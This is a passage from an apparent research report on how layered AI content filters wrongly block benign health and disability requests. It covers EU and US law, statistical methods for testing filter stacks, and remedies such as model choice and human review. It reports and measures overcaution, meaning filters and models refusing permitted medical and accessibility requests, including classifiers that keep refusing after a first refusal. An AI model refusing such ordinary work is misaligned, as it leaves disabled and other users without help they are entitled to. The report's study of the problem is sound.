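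Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. The Act doesn't specifically require error rates for content filters. Because the duty concerns the model, it may not cover a separate filter that a cloud host adds.

The rules for high-risk systems are more useful to owners. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the law. A content filter would plausibly count as a component, though this is untested.

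If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not make that change.

These rules don't apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and in August 2028 for products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The later date would apply to a health app that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification. An app that only answers general questions about health may never count as high-risk.

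The law also divides supervision between authorities. Orrick explains that the EU's AI Office has sole authority over systems whose owner also made the underlying model, and over those built into the largest platforms and search engines. A small health app that uses another company's model fits neither description. A national authority would normally supervise the app while the AI Office supervised the model, so a complaint about a stack could concern both authorities.

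One amendment allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect bias that could harm people's health or rights. A provider might use data about disability to test whether its filter blocks disabled people more often, but the law doesn't require the test.

### Does the Digital Services Act cover a private answer?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry, store or publish other people's information. The duties it imposes depend on the type of service and increase with its size.

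| Duty | Who owes it | Does it cover a block in a private chat? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users' content proportionately, with regard for their fundamental rights | All intermediary services | Possibly |
| Give specific reasons for a restriction | Hosting services, which store users' information | Arguably for a blocked question, probably not for a blocked answer |
| Handle complaints, with qualified staff supervising decisions | Online platforms, which also publish users' information | Probably not |
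| Assess risks to users' rights every year | The largest platforms and search engines | For ChatGPT's search function from January 2027; unclear for ordinary chat |

The right to be given reasons for a decision would help users most. The law, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a company to give the facts behind its decision, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the result, so a reply of only "I can't help with that" would fall far short.

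However, this right covers only information that the user provided. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) accepts that a chatbot's answers don't meet this condition because the model writes them, but argues that users' prompts do because ChatGPT stores them as part of the conversation. If this is correct, a user might be entitled to reasons when an input filter blocks the question but not when an output filter blocks the answer. The user usually can't tell which has happened.

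The right to complain is even less likely to apply. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires online platforms to reverse unjustified decisions and bars them from relying only on automation to handle complaints. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body for little or no money, although its decision isn't binding. But a service counts as an online platform only if it makes information available to the public, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that private prompts don't qualify. Custom versions of ChatGPT that users publish can qualify. LSE's blog also places Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, outside the platform rules because people can reach it only through private messaging.

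*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. It was the first chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, because it is a system related to search.

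None of this would help the health app's users much. The designation covers ChatGPT, not every product built on OpenAI's models. The provider's direct customer is also the app's owner, so any reasons the provider had to give might go to the owner instead of the patient. Ershad (2026) argues that the existing categories don't suit generative AI and proposes a new one.

### Accessibility and disability law

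The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to the products and services it lists, including consumer banking, e-books and online shopping. A health app that sells subscriptions to consumers might be covered as a form of online shopping, unless a very small company runs it. The company that offers the service would be responsible for complying, even if a supplier's filter caused the problem.

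That law is mainly about whether disabled people can perceive, understand and operate a service. A bank whose assistant refused to describe a chart to a blind customer might break the law, because sighted customers could see the chart. An assistant that refuses to answer questions about catheters and sex is harder to challenge on accessibility grounds, because everyone gets the same refusal.

American law could reach further. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits businesses open to the public from using criteria that screen out disabled people, or tend to, unless the criteria are necessary. It also prohibits them from discriminating through contracts or licences, so a business couldn't escape its duties by renting the filter. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act imposes similar duties on organisations that receive federal money, such as most hospitals.

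A disabled person who sued over a blocked question would still face several obstacles:

- Courts disagree about whether Title III covers businesses that exist only online.
- The filter's provider may have no direct relationship with the user.
- The user would probably need evidence that the filter affects disabled people differently, and such evidence is lacking.
- A company could argue that removing the filter would fundamentally change its service or make it unsafe.

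Even a successful private claim under Title III brings a court order rather than compensation, though some state laws allow damages. The strongest case might be against an app that sells descriptions of pictures to blind people and then withholds them, because the service exists to provide access to visual information.

### Do companies pay more for missed harm than for wrongful blocks?

The penalties for missed harm are clearer. From December 2, 2026, an amendment to the AI Act prohibits companies from selling systems that can readily generate intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. No equivalent rule punishes a filter that blocks too many harmless images. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* explains that negotiators added the ban after a surge of such images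 from xAI's chatbot Grok. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that Grok also faces an investigation under the DSA.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, warned before the ban became law that it could go too far. It asked for a clear division of liability and protection for companies that take reasonable precautions. The final text partly meets these requests. It requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and prohibits a deployer's use of a system only if the deployer means to create such images. But an owner that sells an app under its own name may have to meet the stricter test for sellers, which gives it a reason to add another filter.

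In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that act in good faith to restrict material they find objectionable. It also protects companies that supply filtering tools. Courts haven't settled whether the law protects an AI company that withholds its own model's answer. When filters miss harmful material, companies can face lawsuits over deaths, such as one against Character.AI that Lorente and Gardhouse mention.

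Some evidence points the other way. Breaching the DSA's duties to respect users' rights and give reasons can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for its duties on illegal content. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals broke the law because they didn't let users explain why they disagreed with a decision. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* confirms that OpenAI will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, which could include the effects of over-blocking. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that the DSA could, in principle, bring those rights into disputes between platforms and their users.

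International bodies also recognise the problem but have less power to punish it. In a 2025 declaration quoted by EFF, an American digital-rights group, representatives of the United Nations and three regional organisations stated that AI moderation can cause over-removal and discrimination, but the declaration carries no fine.

Companies can also lose customers by blocking too much, as the former DALL-E user shows. This gives companies that run general chatbots a strong reason to refuse less. The incentive is weaker for a provider whose filter wrongly blocks a few patients in someone else's app, because the app's owner loses those users first.

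Companies probably face greater penalties for missing harm than for over-blocking, especially on sexual content and self-harm, where many of the health app's questions fall. But this doesn't prove that fear of penalties causes over-blocking. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default under many of the same laws, so providers evidently have some freedom to choose.

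## How can a stack be tested and its wrongful blocks reduced?

An application's owner can test a stack by sending it benign requests from real users and recording which layer stops each one. The owner also sends harmful requests through the same layers. A few hundred requests can reveal a large problem but not a rare one. To reduce wrongful blocks, the owner can remove or replace its own filters, offer a choice of models, or have people review blocks. Only the provider can turn off its own fixed filters or explain their blocks more clearly. The statistical methods for testing are well established, but the evidence for the remedies is much weaker. It consists mostly of documentation, users' reports and tests of single filters, and none of it compares a stack of different vendors' filters before and after a change.

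### Collecting the requests

The test needs requests from the app's own users, because a filter's error rate can vary several-fold between datasets. With users' consent, the owner can draw a random sample of real requests and have two people check that each is benign. The sample should be collected before the first filter, since the model's records contain only requests that the application filter has passed. First attempts are best, because people often reword a question after it is blocked.

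A random sample may include very few disabled people. The owner can pay disabled users to contribute more examples, such as photographs taken by blind people, messages typed on speech devices, and short, literal questions from people with intellectual disabilities. The owner should report each group's results separately and, when calculating an overall rate, weight each group's results by its share of real users. To protect privacy, the owner can replace names and other personal details with invented ones rather than blanking them out, which could change how the model responds.

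The owner also needs to test the stack with harmful requests on similar subjects, such as requests for pornography or encouragement to self-harm. The owner should tell the provider about the test first, because some providers penalise accounts that send high-risk requests. OpenAI tells customers never to submit known child sexual abuse material to its moderation API.

### Running each layer and then the whole stack

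The test then has five steps:

1. Run the application's input filter alone on every request, and save its scores as well as its decisions.
2. Turn that filter off, send the same requests to the model, and record what the provider's filters and the model do.
3. Run the application's output filter on the answers from step 2.
4. Send every request through the finished app, including its instructions and any documents it retrieves.
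5. Repeat the test after every update to a filter or model.

Turning off the application filter in step 2 stops it from masking the provider's errors. But testers can't turn off every layer. On Azure, for example, most customers can't stop the filter from blocking high-severity content, so they can't find out how the model would have answered those requests.

Azure has two features that help with testing. It can report a severity grade even for content it doesn't block, so one run can show what several thresholds would do. According to Microsoft, a customer can also choose a different filter configuration for each request by adding a header, so a tester can send the same question under two configurations within seconds. The header doesn't work for requests with images, which always get the default filter, so it won't help test an app that describes photographs to blind people. An agent's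 own filter overrides the model's, so a test of an agent has to go through the agent.

Refusals are easy to miscount. Anthropic documents that when a tester sends Claude a batch of requests, a refused request comes back marked as succeeded. Anthropic's classifiers also keep refusing if a conversation continues after a refusal, so each test request needs a new conversation.

For each request, the log should include the time, the model version, the filter settings, the full response and the layer that stopped it. It should also include the cloud region, since changing region apparently solved Mujtaba's problem with refused medical bookings. As an example of a detailed log, *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, recorded five different refusal messages from providers and counted how many trials each one ended. One message about cybersecurity appeared in 38 trials with Claude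 Opus 5 and ended all of them.

The owner can measure the overall result by counting every false refusal regardless of layer, as Alotaibi and Ahmed do, but needs separate counts for each layer to know what to fix. Zhang and colleagues point out that separating a guard model's refusals from those of the model behind it takes no extra resources during a test.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer is a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. A language model could do this, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests directly on the model's labels. Even a judge that agrees well with people can make systematic errors that create a false difference between two systems. Arawjo recommends having people label a sample of the answers, using those labels to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the results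 for it. Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human labels to make this correction. With only 400 answers, an owner could have people read them all.

### How much a few hundred requests can show

Suppose the health app's stack blocks 35 of 400 benign requests, or about 8.8%. The standard 95% confidence interval for a rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of requests. Here the square root is about 0.014, so the margin is about 2.8 percentage points and the true rate is probably between 6% and 11.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many requests.

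This formula works poorly for small samples and for rates near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data with a known true rate. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which free software can calculate. For 35 blocks in 400 requests, the Wilson interval runs from 6.4% to 11.9%.

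The standard formula fails if the stack blocks nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose 300 benign requests all get through. If the true rate of wrongful blocks were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be much above 1%, but the test can't show that it is zero. In an app with 10,000 benign requests a day, a 1% rate would still mean 100 wrongful blocks daily.

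Results for small groups are much less certain. If 40 of the 400 requests came from disabled people and the stack blocked 5 of them, the measured rate would be 12.5%, but the Wilson interval would run from about 5% to 26%. That range is too wide to show whether the stack treats disabled people differently, which is the main reason to collect extra requests from them.

These calculations also assume independent requests. Twenty requests from each of 20 people provide less information than one request from each of 400, because one person's requests tend to be alike. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in tests with several questions about one passage, and even the standard correction for it was unreliable with small samples. The simplest solution is to use one request per person.

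### Comparing two configurations

The best way for the owner to learn what would happen without the application filter is to compare results for the same requests with and without it. The numbers below follow the earlier example, in which the two filters' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Test set | Blocked by both filters together | Blocked by the provider filter alone | Requests whose result changes |
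|---|---|---|---|
| 400 benign requests | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| 100 harmful requests | 88 | 80 | 8 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the requests whose result changes. If the two configurations were equally strict, each of these requests would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance that all 11 benign requests would change in the same direction is 2 × (½)¹¹, or about 0.1%, so the difference is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the owner had treated the totals of 27 and 16 as coming from two separate samples, the equivalent probability would be about 8%, which researchers usually consider inconclusive. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this test, along with Wilson intervals, to compare the safety of language models.

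Replacing one filter with another can free some benign requests and block others. Suppose the new filter allows 12 benign requests that the old one blocked, but blocks 4 that the old one allowed. If the two filters were equally likely to block benign requests, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the owner would need to test more requests before concluding that the new filter is better.

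The effect on harmful requests matters just as much. In the example, removing the application filter lets through 8 more of the 100 harmful requests. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 8 going in the same direction would be under 1%. But harmful requests are much rarer in real use than in the test, so the owner has to adjust for their share of real traffic before weighing the extra harm against the harmless requests that are no longer blocked.

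A test that uses only benign requests can make a weaker filter look better. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested different guard models in a system that searches for information and writes reports. The system refused 3.73% of benign requests with GPT-4o as the guard, compared with 5.90% with GPT-5. But GPT-4o stopped less harm, 53.61% compared with 62.53%.

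An owner who tries 20 thresholds may find one that looks best by luck. They should check that threshold on requests they didn't use to choose it.

### Testing again after an update

The same method can show whether an update has changed anything. The owner reruns a fixed set of requests and compares each result with the previous run. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so the owner should first run the set several times without changing anything, to see how much the results normally vary.

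An update to a moderation model can greatly change how much it flags. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, adharbertwork described switching to a newer version of the company's moderation model. Using custom thresholds, the old model had flagged about 10 of the few thousand items the developer checked each day, while the new one flagged about 1,000. Raising the thresholds didn't solve the problem. This is one developer's account, but it shows why an owner can't assume that old thresholds will work with a new model.

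In this case the developer had chosen to switch. Providers can also change a filter without telling customers, so the owner should run the test on a regular schedule as well as after announced updates.

### Which remedies need the provider

The owner can apply some remedies alone, but only to its own filters.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace an application filter | The owner | More missed harm |
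| Use scores instead of automatic blocks | The owner, if the provider offers this | Delays, and more responsibility for the owner |
| Let adults choose a content setting | Whoever runs the filter | Age checks |
| Let users choose a model | The owner, with several providers | Money and uneven protection |
| Use a classifier designed with a community | The owner and the community | Expert labelling, and a new source of errors |
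| Have people review blocks | The owner, for its own filters | Staff time and privacy |
| Report which layer blocked a request and why | The provider, then the owner | Some help to attackers |
| Exempt a clinical or assistive product | The provider | A lost safeguard and paperwork |

### Removing a filter or using its scores

An application filter is redundant if it blocks little harm that the provider's filters would miss. Removing it may let through few additional benign requests, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with the guard model in their stack. Before removing a filter, the app's owner should check that the provider's filter is on, and keep checking afterward, because a change in the provider's defaults could leave the app with little protection.

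Removing a layer can also make the app faster. Microsoft estimates that each point where its system checks content adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured average delays of about 1.5 seconds for Llama Guard and 0.04 seconds for a smaller classifier. But the slower filter, Llama Guard, scored better on all five sets of prompts used to test usability.

An owner can replace a filter instead of removing it. *TRACE* found that Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models had much higher false positive rates than false negative rates at every stage it tested. An owner with a similar filter might reduce wrongful blocks by switching to one with more balanced error rates.

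Developers can also get scores without an automatic block. OpenAI lets them request moderation scores for both the question and the answer when they call a model. The model still writes its answer, and developers decide how their app handles it. A health app could, for example, allow medical content with a moderate sexual score and send only the highest-scoring answers to a reviewer.

If the app streams the answer, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, so the app must either make the user wait or show unchecked text. The scoring can also return an error, so the owner has to decide in advance whether to show unscored answers. This option doesn't switch off OpenAI's separate checks for dangerous requests. On Azure, an equivalent setting for the main harm categories needs Microsoft's approval.

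### Settings for adults

Users differ in what they want to see, so an app can let adults decide. Heung and colleagues showed disabled social media users designs with one switch for all ableist content and others with a separate switch for each type. These settings would hide posts only from the person who chose them.

Adults can turn ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting on or off. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the setting makes the model more cautious about subjects such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. Turning it off removes that extra caution, but the page doesn't say that this loosens any other safeguard. Turning it off would therefore help someone who had turned it on by mistake, but not someone whose question an ordinary filter had blocked.

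Some adults can't change the setting. A school or employer may control it, and ChatGPT may place an adult in its teen version if it predicts that they are under 18. The adult then has to verify their age, which means giving up some privacy and can be hard for some disabled people. An independent app can offer a similar setting for its own filter, but turning it off won't affect the provider's filter.

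### A choice of models: PiccyBot

PiccyBot is a phone app that describes photographs and videos to blind people. Its developer announced it on AppleVis in *New AI app for describing images and video* (van der Spek, 2024) and has discussed it with users there since. Users of the paid version can choose among models from several companies, so if one model refuses to describe a picture, they can try another.

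In August 2025, a user called Laszlo tested two of the models on adult photographs. Laszlo had been part of the experiences shown and so could judge the descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an unexplained error for every picture. xAI's Grok 4 described them all and answered follow-up questions, with some minor inaccuracies. Van der Spek said Grok was the only uncensored model available at the time and kept it in the app for that reason. In March 2026, Laszlo still called Grok "quite uncensored" in the same thread.

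This is the most direct evidence that any of these remedies works, but it comes from one person and a few pictures, none of which Laszlo described as medical. It also applies only to photographs. Grok couldn't describe videos in PiccyBot, so the app sent them to another model, and one user complained that those descriptions were as censored as before.

Offering a choice of models costs money. The developer pays the model companies for each description, while users can buy a lifetime subscription with a single payment. Van der Spek left GPT-5 out at first while watching its cost, and later had to add security because outside services were using PiccyBot's access to paid models. Some users also found the list of models confusing. An owner could help by saying which models are more likely to describe bodies or medical images.

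Each extra model a user tries may also give another company a copy of an intimate photograph. Van der Spek said that PiccyBot doesn't store pictures and that the model companies see PiccyBot's address instead of the user's, but that some of those companies may use the data. At the time, one option, Llama 4, ran on a local server that deleted everything after use. A permissive model may also describe pornography to a child or help someone study a picture taken without consent, so the owner still needs rules about who can use it.

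PiccyBot also has an option that combines descriptions from OpenAI, Google and Mistral models and keeps only the details that all of them mention. Van der Spek designed it to remove invented details. It could also remove true ones, because a scar or rash that one cautious model leaves out will be missing from the combined description. Someone trying to avoid over-blocking would do better to choose a single model.

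### Classifiers for particular communities

A classifier designed with disabled people could apply their idea of harm instead of a general one. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) tried this for blind people and people with dwarfism in *Harm is not Universal*. Disability experts wrote guidelines, which two advocacy organisations helped refine. The experts labelled 2,400 AI-generated images and judged about 35% harmful, although existing safety classifiers had rated them all safe. The harmful images included blind people wearing blindfolds in everyday scenes and adults with dwarfism shown as fantasy characters.

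Existing models given the guidelines without examples often did worse than random guessing. With examples or more specific questions, GPT-4o reached F1 scores of 0.50 for one community and 0.78 for the other. F1 combines the share of harmful images a classifier finds with how often its flags are correct, and a perfect score is 1. By comparison, general safety classifiers score about 0.9 on the harms they were designed for.

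This research was about missed harm, so it doesn't show that such classifiers reduce wrongful blocks. Adding one to an existing stack would create more blocks, including some wrongful ones. To reduce wrongful blocks, an owner would have to replace a general application filter with the community's classifier and train it on benign examples, such as clinical photographs and questions about catheters. Each community would also need its own labelled data, and the fine-tuned models in the study were sensitive to changes in the guidelines.

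A cheaper approach is to write a custom rule for a general language model, such as "allow clinical descriptions of the body". *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) found that models don't reliably follow such rules. One rule covered offensive wording but excluded mild, joking or quoted uses. On comments from the Civil Comments dataset, four models applied it correctly only 57% to 63% of the time, and they often flagged language that the rule allowed. The exact figures are uncertain because the study derived the correct answers from another model's ratings, but an owner should still test a custom rule before relying on it.

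### Human review

A person can often see that a blocked question is medical. OpenAI suggests using moderation scores to send content to human reviewers. Those reviewers could release wrongly blocked requests and save them for the next test, but they can release only what the owner's filters have blocked. If the provider's filter then blocks a released request, staff have to answer the question themselves or refer the user elsewhere.

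Review also takes time. In the earlier example, the stack blocks 748 of every 10,000 requests. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 25 hours, and someone with an urgent question might not be able to wait. The owner could review only a sample, which would help improve the filter but wouldn't help most of the people it had blocked.

The loss of privacy may be an even bigger problem. Someone who asked an AI about sex after a spinal cord injury may have done so to avoid telling another person. The app should therefore get the user's permission before showing a blocked question to a reviewer, and offer another source of help to anyone who says no.

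### Error codes and exemptions

The provider knows which of its filters blocked a request, so it can include the layer, category and severity in the error. The request stays blocked, but the owner may be able to tell from the error which threshold to raise, as with the gas detector. The owner can label blocks by its own filters and pass on the provider's explanation, but it can't supply details that the provider withholds. Including these details should have few drawbacks, except that detailed codes for dangerous subjects could help attackers.

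An exemption goes further by turning off a provider's filter for one product. It could suit a transcription tool whose users are all verified clinicians, since the provider would know who had access. But someone could steal a clinician's login, and harmful text could get through with one fewer check. The provider may also require audit logs, which are a privacy risk if they contain patients' notes.

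When Müller asked for an exemption for such a tool, a volunteer on Microsoft's forum recommended sending a risk assessment, proof of access controls, and examples of the blocked phrases. A stack test could supply those examples and show how often the blocks occur. Most customers can't apply for an exemption, so even good evidence may not be enough.

A Microsoft moderator also suggested that a clinician approve each transcript before the model receives it. This could catch transcription errors, but the filter could again block an approved note that said "no self-injury intentions", and removing the phrase would leave out something the clinician has to record. Müller wrote that the company would have to change providers if there was no solution. The company could first run the blocked phrases through another provider's filter to see whether switching would help.
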